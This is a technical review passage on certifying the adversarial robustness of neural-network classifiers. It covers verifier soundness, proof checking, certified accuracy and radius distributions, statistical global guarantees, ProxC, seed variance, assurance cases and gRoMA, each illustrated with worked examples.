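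A fixed-point program stores numbers as integers with a common scale. Additions are then exact unless they overflow, so their order doesn't matter, and the rounding error in multiplications has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention this as a possible route to practical soundness but don't test it. The conversion creates a slightly different network, so the designer has to establish its accuracy and certificates again. Some architectures are also harder to convert. Voráček and Hein note that an existing integer-only smoothing method doesn't cover transformers, and that its certificates are approximate because they rely on the continuous normal distribution.

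**Proofs that another program can check.** Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but checking a "robust" verdict requires a proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) made Marabou record its case splits as a tree, with a short piece of arithmetic at the end of each branch showing that it contains no counterexample. On the toy network's branch from x = -1 to x = 0, for example, a counterexample would need h2 to be at least 1.5, but h2 is at most 1. The checker only has to combine each branch's inequalities, confirm that they contradict each other, and confirm that the branches cover every case.

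Checking the proof catches bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but the check can also fail when the verdict is right and only the proof is flawed. Proofs can be very large, and a method that always produced short ones would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is one attempt to shrink them.

The proof checker must be reliable too. Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) therefore presents a separate checker that is formally proved sound. Even a perfect checker confirms only a statement about the network as computed in exact real arithmetic, so the deployed program still needs an allowance for rounding.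 VNN-COMP doesn't yet require checkable proofs, but its organisers have made requiring them a long-term goal.

**A fixed execution environment.** If the deployed program always uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding, a verifier can follow them exactly, and interval bounds become sound in practice. The bounds then apply to the program as well as the function, without a separate allowance for every possible order, but the verifier can still have bugs. *TAO* (2025) describes the loss of performance and the engineering work involved in making neural-network software reproducible as "non-trivial," because much of the software's speed comes from letting the hardware schedule the work freely. The certificate applies only to that environment. A new graphics card, a library update or a different number of inputs per batch can change the order of the sums, and the operator would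 then have to show that the old bounds still hold or certify the predictions again.

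## From single inputs to claims about the whole classifier

Suppose an insurer runs a verifier on the classifier's predictions for 1,000 old application forms, and the verifier certifies 600 of them. Each certificate is a claim about one form and depends only on the proof being correct and the program matching it. Saying that 60% of these forms have certificates adds no new assumption, but it describes only these 1,000 forms. The insurer probably cares more about future applicants. If the 1,000 forms are independent draws from the same population as future applications, the Clopper-Pearson method gives 95% confidence that the verifier could certify at least 57% of future predictions.

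That "if" is a strong assumption. It fails when the insurer starts advertising to a new group of customers, when an attacker chooses which forms to send, or when the developer picked this classifier because it did well on these 1,000 forms. Even when the assumption holds, the 57% applies to applicants in general and doesn't identify which ones have robust predictions.

A system can avoid the extrapolation by certifying each input when it arrives. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this as the standard use of a certificate, in which the system uses a prediction if it can certify it and otherwise abstains. The certificate then requires no assumption about where the input came from, although predicting how often the system will abstain still requires one. Certifying every input can also take a lot of computing time. With 2,000 noisy copies per image, smoothing would require 60,000 runs of the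 network every second for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second.

### Certified accuracy and what one radius hides

Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs both correctly classified and certified at a given radius, depends on the certification method as well as the classifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) counts robust inputs that a verifier fails to certify as false negatives. These make certified accuracy only a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. Mu and Lim argue that the bounds offer limited insight into true robustness because the gap between them is often large and few models improve on both. This criticism is too harsh when the gap is small. If a verifier certifies 60% of the test inputs and attacks fail on 65%, we know the robust accuracy on those inputs to within five points.

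A more basic limitation is that certified accuracy uses a single radius. Suppose two classifiers label all 100 test images correctly, and we know every robust radius exactly. Both have a radius of 10/255 on 60 images. On the other 40, the first classifier has a radius of 7/255 and the second has a radius of 0.5/255. At the usual limit of 8/255, both have a certified accuracy of 60%. At 6/255, the first has 100% and the second still has 60%.

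The ranking of two classifiers can also change with the radius. Of the two smoothed ImageNet classifiers in the section on randomized smoothing, the ResNet-50 is slightly ahead at a radius of zero, but the transformer leads by seven points at 0.75.

Averaging the radii avoids choosing a threshold, but two classifiers that hardly anyone would call equally robust can have the same average. The better of the two classifiers in the example has an average radius of 8.8/255, and so does a classifier with a radius of 1/255 on 90 images and 79/255 on the other ten.

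### The distribution of robust radii

The whole distribution of robust radii is a fuller summary, because it shows what share of inputs has a radius smaller than any given distance. Annelot Bosman and colleagues introduced these "robustness distributions" for neural networks. In *Robustness Margin*, a 2025 follow-up, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues reduce the distribution back to one number, but they start from a tolerated failure rate instead of a distance. If the tolerated rate is 5%, they report the radius that 95% of correctly classified inputs reach. They call this radius the robustness margin, but "5% radius" is a less confusing name because it is a distance, not a difference between scores.

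With 100 measured radii sorted from smallest to largest, the 95% confidence interval for the 5% radius runs from the 2nd radius to the 11th. The calculation uses only the binomial distribution of how many of the 100 inputs have radii below the true 5% radius, so the interval is valid whatever the curve's shape.

This works badly with few inputs. With 20 radii, there is a 36% chance that all of them lie above the true 5% radius, and then no interval made from them can contain it. A two-sided 95% interval requires this chance to be below 2.5%, which takes at least 72 radii. Kielhöfer and colleagues found the method unreliable below about 20 inputs, but its stated confidence is still too high with well over 20.

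They also tried assuming that the logarithms of the radii follow a normal distribution, which Bosman and colleagues had found to be roughly true. In tests on three networks for handwritten digits, they then needed about 100 radii instead of about 200 to tell reliably which of two networks had the larger 5% radius. With too few radii, both methods usually reported a tie rather than the wrong winner.

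Three networks is a small sample, and the curve may have a different shape for others. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020), which proposes measuring an approximate radius for every input at run time, tested whether the radii themselves were normally distributed. It found no significant departure from normality for 25 networks and rejected normality for 9. A normal curve and a log-normal one can look alike in the middle and still differ at the smallest radii, which determine the 5% radius.

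The distribution also leaves out every input that the network misclassifies. A network that is right on only half of its inputs can still have a large 5% radius, so the radius should appear alongside the ordinary accuracy.

### Claims about inputs nobody has tested

*Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposed requiring a network to be robust with at least a stated probability over the distribution of its inputs, rather than at every input. Since then, researchers have looked for ways to establish this probability from a sample of inputs.

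Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PROSAC*, use a hypothesis test to make a claim about the whole classifier. They run a particular attack on a calibration set of labelled inputs that were not used in training. If the attack succeeds rarely enough, they declare that it succeeds on less than a chosen share of all inputs, whatever settings the attacker chooses. The test limits the probability of declaring this when it is false. The claim extends to future inputs from the same distribution, but only for the attack tested, so a stronger attack may succeed more often. The test also counts an attack as successful only if the model classified the input correctly beforehand, so a model that is always wrong would pass.

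In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) aim for a claim about all sufficiently confident predictions. Their method reduces each image to two numbers, the network's confidence in its label and the robust radius, as measured by an attack or a verifier. A counterexample is an image whose confidence is at least a threshold κ but whose radius is below a threshold ρ. On a plot of radius against confidence, the counterexamples for any choice of κ and ρ lie in the lower-right corner.

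The sample has to be an epsilon-net, which is a finite set containing at least one point from every region, in a chosen family of regions, whose probability is at least q. The epsilon in the name refers to this probability q, not to a distance. Here the regions are the corners, so if the net contains no counterexample for some κ and ρ, the probability of drawing one is below q.

A random sample of s images is such a net, except with probability d, if

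s ≥ 2/(q × ln 2) × (ln(1/d) + 2 × ln(2s) - ln(1 - e^(-sq/8)))

The 2 in front of ln(2s) measures how complicated the family of corners is. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network. For q = 0.0001 and d = 0.005, it gives 989,534 images. If we had fixed one κ and one ρ in advance, about 53,000 images without a counterexample would have been enough. With the larger sample, we can validly choose any pair after seeing the results.

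An upper limit q on the share of counterexamples among all images is uninformative if hardly any images reach the confidence κ. Blohm and colleagues therefore use the same sample to establish that at least a share p of images reaches κ. Among those images, the share with a radius below ρ is then less than q/p, which comes to 1% when p = 0.01. The whole statement holds with 99% statistical confidence.

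The results form a table that lists each confidence level with the smallest radius found among sampled images classified with at least that confidence. For a new image, the user runs the network once and looks up the radius for the resulting confidence. This would work perfectly in the toy network, whose margin is 1.5 - |x|, because confidence determines the radius. The confidence is 0.82 at x = 0, where the radius is 1.5, and 0.73 at x = 0.5, where the radius is 1. In real networks, confidence and radius are much less closely related.

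Even if at most 1% of images with a confidence of 0.9 or more fall below the table's radius, those with a confidence of exactly 0.9 may fail much more often. If every image is looked up at its own confidence, Blohm and colleagues can prove only that the share of failures is below q times the number of different radii in the table. With 60 different radii, that bound is 0.6% of all images.

### How well the global guarantee held up

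Blohm and colleagues tested the method in 230 runs on 40 networks, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. In most runs, they measured the radii with an attack, so the guarantee applies to the distance at which that attack succeeds, not the true robust radius. They used a verifier to obtain proven radii only for digit networks of up to 1.7 million parameters, with 31,635 images per run and a looser limit of 5% instead of 1%. They tested the largest network, with 9.5 million parameters, only with the attack.

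On 10,000 fresh test images, 211 of the 230 runs were consistent with the guarantee. The other 19 (8%) were not, although the guarantee should fail only 1% of the time. Chance in the test itself accounts for some of the difference, but Blohm and colleagues suspect that most of it comes from the sampling. They point out that five of the six violations for one type of network came from a single split of the data.

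Their explanation is plausible, because nobody had 989,534 independent images. They took the 10,000 or 12,000 images they had held back from training and repeatedly added random noise to them. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a kind of object that the network handles badly, there is about a 37% chance that a sample of 10,000 photographs includes none, and adding noise to the sample won't produce one.

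They also prove how the guarantee weakens when the sample comes from a somewhat different distribution than the inputs in use. Let L be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The limit q/p becomes (q + L)/(p - L). With q = 0.0001 and p = 0.01, a difference of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to about 12%. A difference of 0.005 raises it above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. An insurer would find it very hard to show that next year's applicants will match last year's that closely.

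### ProxC: a cheap test in place of a certificate

The method that Zargarbashi and colleagues propose, ProxC (short for "proxy certificate"), makes a decision about each input on arrival but controls its errors only on average. It replaces most of the work of randomized smoothing with one look at the network's score:

1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled inputs of the kind the system will receive, and try to certify each with ordinary smoothing.
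2. Add noise to each of these inputs once, and record the score that the network gives to the predicted label.
3. Find the lowest threshold for this score at which few enough of the uncertified inputs would pass.
4. In use, determine the label by a vote over 50 noisy copies, as smoothing does. Then add noise once more, and approve the prediction if its score is above the threshold.

A false approval happens when an attacker has changed the prediction and ProxC approves it anyway. If smoothing can certify the clean input, no permitted change alters the prediction, so a false approval is impossible. Step 3 therefore counts only the uncertified inputs.

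An attacker can still change an uncertified input slightly to make approval more likely. The smoothing theorem limits how much this helps, because approval depends on a noisy copy of the input. With sigma = 0.5, keeping false approvals below 5% for changes of up to 0.14 in L2 distance requires a rate below 2.7% on clean inputs. With 500 calibration inputs, up to 12 uncertified ones may therefore be approved, since (12 + 1)/(500 + 1) is about 2.6%.

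The added 1s come from conformal risk control, a general statistical method for keeping an average error rate below a limit. The method treats the next input as one more member of the calibration set and counts it as the worst case. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it requires the calibration inputs and the new clean input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

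The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. In the last row, the system runs the full smoothing certificate whenever ProxC rejects an input.

| Method | Inputs approved | Runs to certify | Runs including the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC, then smoothing | 72.35% | 779 | 829 |

ProxC's error rate was 2.29%, meaning that it approved 2.29% of all images although smoothing could not certify them, so the combination approves 2.29 percentage points more than smoothing alone. Some of these predictions may still be robust. As a share of the approved images, which are the ones a user sees, the error rate is about 4.1%.

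The saving is large, even counting the 50 runs for the label, but it shrinks at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5, ProxC approved 29.01% of images, compared with 54.65% for smoothing. At 0.75, this version could not meet the limit with any useful threshold.

### An average bound and the people it leaves out

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the insurer, 40 of them on paper forms read by a scanner. After small changes to the forms, ProxC wrongly approves the predictions for all 40, but it makes no mistakes on the other 960. The error rate is 4%, so a 5% bound holds even though every approval for a paper applicant is wrong.

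The errors in the tests were uneven, but not to that extreme. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, about 12% of the approved cat and deer photographs had no smoothing certificate, compared with 4% of the approved ships. Errors were also concentrated among photographs that only just passed. Photographs with scores between 0.66 and 0.88 had an error rate of about 10%, compared with 0.1% for the highest-scoring tenth.

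A separate threshold for each class would fix the imbalance between classes, but it would take more data. At a radius of 0.25 and the same 5% limit, ProxC needs at least 62 calibration inputs before it can approve anything. Separate thresholds for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would therefore need at least 62,000 images, more than the whole validation set. Even then, the paper forms would be protected only if someone had defined them as a class.

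The bound also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Zargarbashi and colleagues drew 500 random sets of 100 CIFAR-10 images each and measured the error rate at a radius of zero. The mean was 5.02%, about as intended, but the standard deviation was 2.29 points, so an unlucky user could easily get an error rate of 7%. With 5,000 images per set, the standard deviation fell to 0.45 points.

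An attacker who can choose which inputs to send is a more serious problem, because the guarantee covers small changes to inputs only when those inputs arrive in the usual proportions. An attacker who submits only paper forms stays within the permitted changes and still succeeds every time. Zargarbashi and colleagues accept this limit and suggest ProxC for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

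### Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

All the figures so far describe one trained network. Training begins with random weights and processes the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on the MNIST digits, changing only the seed. They ran alpha-beta-CROWN on the same 100 test digits for every network, with a limit of five minutes per digit.

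| L-infinity limit | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation in ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network as soon as it reached 99.4% accuracy. But the variation in certified robustness is real. Every network was tested on the same digits, so an unlucky choice of digits can't explain it.

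Much of the difference between the networks' certified shares comes from using a single radius. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the mean share falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in radius. If one network's radii are typically 0.001 larger than another's, which is a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image, its certified share at 0.007 could easily be 30 points higher. The networks' distributions of radii would probably have looked much more alike than their certified shares do.

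Ten networks are also too few to measure a standard deviation precisely. If the shares were normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of 28.9 points would run from about 20 to 53. On a second dataset, pictures of the surface of Mars with or without frost, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

Le and Cao compare these numbers with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, including those that introduced LipNeXt and BRONet. Each paper's largest gain was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that such gains are unconvincing.

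The missing intervals are a fair complaint, but the comparison doesn't establish how uncertain those gains are. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples or certified bounds, and used the largest standard deviation from several radii. Most of the 11 papers train or build networks specifically to be certifiable. That might well make results vary less from seed to seed, since training then works directly on the quantity being measured, but testing this would require training with multiple seeds. If the standard deviation were 11.8 points, each method would need about 45 networks for a true difference of 5 points to be twice its standard error, which is hardly realistic for billion-parameter networks.

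A developer might train ten networks and keep the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning on the test set, and that a seed that does well on those inputs may not do well on others. They split the 100 inputs into halves and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 for the digits but as low as 0.311 for the Mars pictures. A weak correlation isn't very surprising with only 50 pictures in each half and small differences between the networks.

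The certified share will look too good on the inputs that the developer used to choose the network. Measuring it again on fresh inputs solves that. The certificates don't have this problem, because each one is a proof about a particular set of weights and holds however the developer chose them. But if the developer retrains the network, even with the same code and data and only a new seed, the old certificates don't apply to the new weights.

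## Assurance frameworks built on single-sample measurements

Suppose the insurer claims that scanning errors will change the decision for fewer than one applicant in a hundred, and offers its 600 certificates as evidence. The certificates alone don't establish this, so the insurer also has to argue that scanning errors fall within the certified changes, that next year's forms will resemble the old ones, and that scanning errors rarely change the 400 predictions without a certificate. An assurance case is a structured argument of this kind, which connects evidence to a claim about a system.

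*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risks, within a defined scope and throughout its life. It calls for a single argument for the whole system because separate reviews leave gaps. For example, a penetration test may cover a robot's software and a safety board may review its mechanics, while nobody checks whether slightly altered sensor data could make the robot move dangerously.

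*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) argues that a claim has to be specific before anyone can judge the evidence for it. "The classifier is robust" is too vague for a certificate to support. "No L-infinity change of up to 8/255 alters the label of this photograph" is specific enough, but it is a much narrower claim than "this vehicle is acceptably safe."

### A distance turned into a trust rating

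DiLuoffo and Michalson (2021), in *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, wanted one model of trust for a whole robot, covering its hardware, software, AI components and suppliers. For the AI components, they start from the distance to the nearest adversarial example. This can be a CLEVER score or a lower bound from CNN-Cert, a verifier that encloses each layer between linear bounds. They then define a rating

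R_m = ||x - y||, with R_m above 0 and at most 1

where x is "the certified region" and y is "the AI implementation."

This formula can't be computed as written, because no distance is defined between a region and a network. The direction of the scale is also unclear. In one sentence the rating gets worse as the distance grows, with 1 as the worst value, and in the next a more robust network gets a higher score. DiLuoffo and Michalson admit that this area is less mature than the others they cover.

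A clearer formula would still have to combine distances measured for single inputs into a rating of the whole network. Averaging CLEVER scores, the obvious method, can give a misleading rating. In the ImageNet results in the section on CLEVER, Inception-v3 had the highest average score of the three networks and ResNet-50 the lowest, but the average distances at which attacks succeeded ranked the three in the opposite order.

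The rating also has to fit into the rest of the trust model. DiLuoffo and Michalson suggest a Bayesian network, a graph that combines conditional probabilities. But a radius of 0.3 is not a probability of 30%, and the survey doesn't explain how to convert a radius into a probability.

A rating from one input applies only to that input. An average over many inputs may be of little use if an attacker can choose the input. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes this objection to robust accuracy, which gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack. The paper doesn't combine the number and severity of the failures an audit finds into a single score.

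### Verified regions as run-time guards

The University of York hosts guidance from SAFESCAD, a project on cars that share control with the driver. In this guidance, *Verification of the learned model*, by Grese and Pasareanu, recommends using a verifier to find the robust radius, which is the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction. Their example is a classifier that predicts whether a driver's reaction time will be slow, medium or fast.

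The verifier can also look for the smallest change that produces a particular label, which is useful when some errors matter more than others. A car that is about to hand over control can probably tolerate mistaking a fast driver for a medium one, but not mistaking a slow driver for a fast one.

Grese and Pasareanu use the term "sensitivity" for the smallest change to a single feature that alters the prediction. It helps identify the features that matter most, but it gives little information about the effect of changing several features together. For example, if the label changes once two features have moved by a total of 1, each feature has a sensitivity of 1, but moving both by 0.5 is enough to change the label.

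The guidance adds clustering to cover more than single inputs. An algorithm groups similar inputs that share a label, and the verifier finds a radius around the centre of each group within which the prediction is constant. These "safe regions" can serve as guards while the system is running. If a new input lies inside a region of verified radius r, at a distance d from its centre, the prediction can't change within a distance of r - d from that input, so a simple lookup certifies it.

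In the toy network, suppose the inputs -0.4, 0 and 0.4 form a cluster and the verifier proves a radius of 1.2 around their centre at 0. A new input of 0.9 then gets a certified radius of 0.3 without another proof. Its true robust radius is 0.6, so the shortcut certifies only half of it.

This should work best for inputs with few features, such as measurements of a driver. For photographs, the verified radii in earlier sections are so small that a region would rarely contain a second photograph. A region's label can also be wrong, because the true label is known only for the examples in the cluster.

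A safe region is useful only if inputs actually fall into it, and counting the regions doesn't tell us how often that happens.

### Weighting failures by how often inputs occur

In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) propose certifying cameras that detect other aircraft mainly with a separate certification dataset, preferably collected by an independent party, in which each flying condition is about as common as in service. They decided not to rely on proofs. They note that existing proofs mostly concern individual inputs, whereas certification would require robustness for all possible inputs. They also doubt that anyone can formally specify a property such as working well in all weather.

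The operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system will meet in use, makes that last requirement precise. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine it with robustness measurements, extending a model that Xingyu Zhao and colleagues had presented earlier that year. Their aim is to estimate the probability that the network will misclassify the next input. The model works as follows:

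1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same true label.
2. Use operating data to estimate the probability that the next input falls into each cell.
3. Determine each cell's true label, draw random inputs from the cell, and measure how often the network gets them wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its probability, and add up the results.

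Step 3 compares predictions with the true label and not with the original prediction, because only astuteness can support a claim about reliability.

Suppose there are only three cells:

| Cell | Probability of the next input | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 |
| Less common | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.00030 |
| Rare | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00100 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.00136 |

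The network misclassifies about 1 in 735 inputs, and nearly three quarters of the errors come from the rarest cell. Halving the failure rate in that cell would reduce the overall rate by 37%, compared with 2% for the common cell. The result also depends on the profile. If the rare cell really receives 20% of the inputs and the common one 50%, the overall rate rises to 0.00235, or about 1 in 426.

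The developer also has the least data on the rare cell. A plain average of the three failure rates would avoid the need to estimate the profile, but it gives 0.0037, almost three times the correct figure.

Images have far too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs an approximate image from them. They estimate the profile from the compressed data, which has 8 dimensions for handwritten digits and 16 for CIFAR-10. They treat the ball around each reconstructed image as a cell, test a random selection of these balls, and take a weighted average of the failure rates.

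### The seven assumptions

Dong and colleagues state their assumptions openly. The right-hand column gives a way each one can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| True labels are constant within some distance r, and existing data reveals r | The closest pair of inputs with different labels may not be in the data |
| The data represents the operational profile | Developers often collect equal numbers of each class |
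| All inputs in a cell smaller than r have the same true label | The estimate of r is too large |
| The network beats random guessing in every cell | It may be consistently wrong on unfamiliar inputs |
| Inputs are spread evenly within each cell | Real changes, such as in lighting, follow patterns |
| Estimates for different cells are independent | All the cell probabilities come from one fitted curve |
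| For images, the only important uncertainty comes from which balls are tested | The fitted profile may itself be wrong |

For handwritten digits, the balls have an L-infinity radius of 0.3. As an earlier section described, a person could change the true label of about a quarter of test digits within that limit, so the third assumption does not hold for every image in a ball. This matters little here, because random noise almost never turns one digit into another.

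The fourth assumption causes more trouble. A cell that contains labelled examples takes its true label from them, and a cell with conflicting labels gets a failure rate of 1, which is cautious. But most cells in a large input space contain no examples, so the model uses the majority vote of the network's own predictions as the true label. If the network labels every input in such a cell "cat" but the correct label is "dog," the model records a failure rate of 0 instead of 1.

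### Comparing the estimates with ordinary test error

The table compares the results with test error, the share of ordinary test inputs that each network misclassified. The first dataset comes from a challenge that Siemens Mobility set, in which a network classifies points in a square. Dong and colleagues divided that square into 62,500 cells.

| Data and training | Test error | Estimated misclassification probability |
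|---|---|---|
| Points, Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Digits, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

If the data represents the operational profile, as the second assumption states, test error already estimates the misclassification probability. The two columns should then be close for the three sets of points, whose cells are tiny. But the model's estimate for the sparse data is almost ten times lower than the test error. Dong and colleagues describe these networks as very robust and regard their result as more informative than test error. The gap more likely comes from the vote in empty cells, which hides errors wherever the network is consistently wrong.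 That would also explain why the gap is smallest for the dense data, where fewer cells are empty.

With ordinary training, the estimate for the digits is about one-fiftieth of the test error. The cells surround reconstructions of images from the whole dataset, and the network was trained on six out of seven of those images. It probably does better near the images it was trained on.

For CIFAR-10, the cells have a radius of 0.1, so a random draw changes every colour value by up to 25 steps. The figure of 31.5% therefore applies to very noisy photographs, and the ordinary network would do much better on clean ones. The ordinary network has the lower test error, but the adversarially trained network scores better under the reliability model, so a developer choosing between them has to know how noisy the camera's images will be.

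The stated precision is also doubtful. For the Siemens points, the estimate is 0.4891% and the 97.5% upper confidence bound is 0.4899%. That narrow gap depends on treating errors in different cells as independent. But the curve that Dong and colleagues fitted to the profile has a smoothing width of 0.2, fifty times the width of a cell, so if it is too low in one cell, it is probably too low in thousands of neighbouring ones. The published bounds match the stated formula only if the column labelled as variances contains standard deviations. If it does contain variances, the upper bound should be about 0.9%.

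Plain testing seems to match the rigour of the cell model with weaker assumptions, although Dong and colleagues doubt that any other reliability model does. If about 2,200 labelled inputs drawn from actual use produce no errors, the misclassification probability is below 0.00136 with 95% confidence, assuming only that the inputs represent the operational profile. The cell model can still help to find where a network fails or to use unlabelled data.

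### From a misclassification to an accident

Misclassifying an image causes harm only when a machine acts on the result. Dong and colleagues therefore embed their estimate of the misclassification probability in a safety case, the type of assurance case that British regulation requires for nuclear installations. The top claim is that the whole system is acceptably safe. The argument breaks this claim down into requirements for each component, and the estimate is the evidence for one of them.

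The main example is an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. Experts first carry out a hazard and operability study, going through the system's data flows with guide words such as "too late" or "wrong value" and asking what could follow. They find, among other things, that a misclassified object can bring the vehicle too close to the equipment it is inspecting. A fault tree then shows which combinations of component failures lead to that event. Engineers can work backwards from a tolerable probability for the event to a tolerable failure rate for the classifier.

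The example does not take that last step, because it has an estimated failure rate but no requirement to compare it with. Dong and colleagues suggest that the vehicle should be at least as safe as human divers or remote operators, but warn that statistics on how often those people fail may be lacking and urge the industry to collect them. The case study also covers only classification. Locating an object, detecting it in time and tracking it would each need a separate measure.

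In the underwater simulation, adversarial training lowered the estimated misclassification probability. But for a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs, it reduced mean average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1, from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images. For one-way signs, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

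The model was also applied to CORONET, a decision tree with 11 inputs that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The model's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 plain random draws. The agreement is good evidence that the sampling works, but it doesn't test whether the operational profile is right.

### gRoMA: averaging the scores of many inputs

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) uses a simpler method to estimate a classifier's robustness from single inputs. It draws inputs from one category and computes a RoMA score (the estimated probability that a random change causes no failure) for each one that the network classifies correctly. It then averages the scores and calculates a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sample average differs from the true average by more than a given amount.

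One study tested a DenseNet on 100 images from each CIFAR-10 category, with random changes of up to 0.04. The average scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, and each category took less than 21 minutes. The aeroplane images all showed a single type of airliner, so that score may not apply to other aircraft.

The meaning of these percentages is not entirely clear. By definition, the score is the probability that a random change moves the network's confidence in the label by less than 0.07. But the algorithm calls RoMA, which instead estimates how often the confidence in a wrong label exceeds a threshold.

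Levy and colleagues conclude that aeroplanes are significantly more robust than the other categories, but they allow an error of 5 percentage points, and the ten scores differ by at most 0.4 points.

Even the 5-point margin is not proven. For n independent values that always lie in a range of width w, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error larger than t to

2 × e^(-2 × n × t² / w²)

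A RoMA score can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so w is 1. With 100 images and t = 0.05, the limit is 1.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Levy and colleagues report less than 0.0016 for every category because they assume that all scores lie within five standard deviations of the average, which makes w much smaller.

Earlier results from Levy and Katz show that this assumption can fail. For 1,000 aeroplane images and a different network, they found an average failure probability of 0.857% with a standard deviation of 5.18 points. Since a failure probability can't be negative, a spread that large requires at least one image with a failure probability of 32% or more, which is at least six standard deviations above the average. If gRoMA allowed for the full range from 0 to 1, it would need about 1,060 images per category for a 5-point margin at 99% confidence, which is still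 quite practical.

The same figures imply that most aeroplane images had a failure probability close to zero while a few failed very often, a difference that the average does not show.

The average excludes some images. In the same experiment, RoMA gave no result for about 10% of the images because their scores didn't fit a normal curve even after the transformation. gRoMA also skips every image that the network misclassifies before any perturbation. These made up 6.3% of the test set for the DenseNet.

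### An authority sets the limit, a developer measures

In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed turning gRoMA into a two-stage pass-or-fail test for high-risk AI systems. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest tolerable failure probability and specifies the changes the system must withstand. In the second, the developer uses gRoMA to compute an upper bound on the system's failure probability. The system passes if this bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

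The argument for separating the stages is convincing, and it doesn't depend on gRoMA. How many failures society should accept is a question of values, which no measurement can settle. Levy and Perl compare this decision to setting a speed limit, where society implicitly accepts some accidents in return for mobility. If developers choose the limit on failures themselves, they can do so after seeing their own results, and the people affected may never find out what it was. If the limit is published, those people can contest it, and anyone with access to the system can repeat the test and show that a certificate is wrong.

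One part of the proposal undermines this separation. When the scores don't follow a normal curve, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing or redefining the set of changes until they do. A test of a language model, for instance, could replace words with similar ones instead of introducing typing errors. They want the certificate to list whatever it leaves out, but users will still make typing errors. The authority chose the set of changes because those changes happen in use, and a developer shouldn't be able to replace it with one that suits the statistics. Simply counting failures would avoid the problem, because a count doesn't require the scores to follow a normal curve.

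### Testing the braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an emergency braking system that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They adopt aviation's limit of 10^-9 failures per hour and divide it among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. This is the same kind of weighted sum Dong and colleagues use. The developer then runs gRoMA on images of pedestrians, and the network passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 10^-9.

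But gRoMA's result is a failure rate per changed image, whereas the limit is per hour, and Levy and Perl give no conversion. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour. If every misclassified image counted as a failure, the limit per image would have to be about 10^-14. That would be far too strict, because missing a pedestrian in one picture does no harm if the system detects the person in the next. But successive pictures are very similar, so the system may well miss the same person in all of them. Dong and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only the image in which an object first appears.

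Suppose we ignore the units and accept 10^-9 per image. Levy and Perl point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the necessary number of images in advance, but they don't do the calculation. For an upper bound with 99% confidence, the number is

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10^-9)²), or about 2.3 × 10^18

At the speed that Levy and Katz report for RoMA, 10,000 images in 37 minutes, this would take one machine about 16 billion years.

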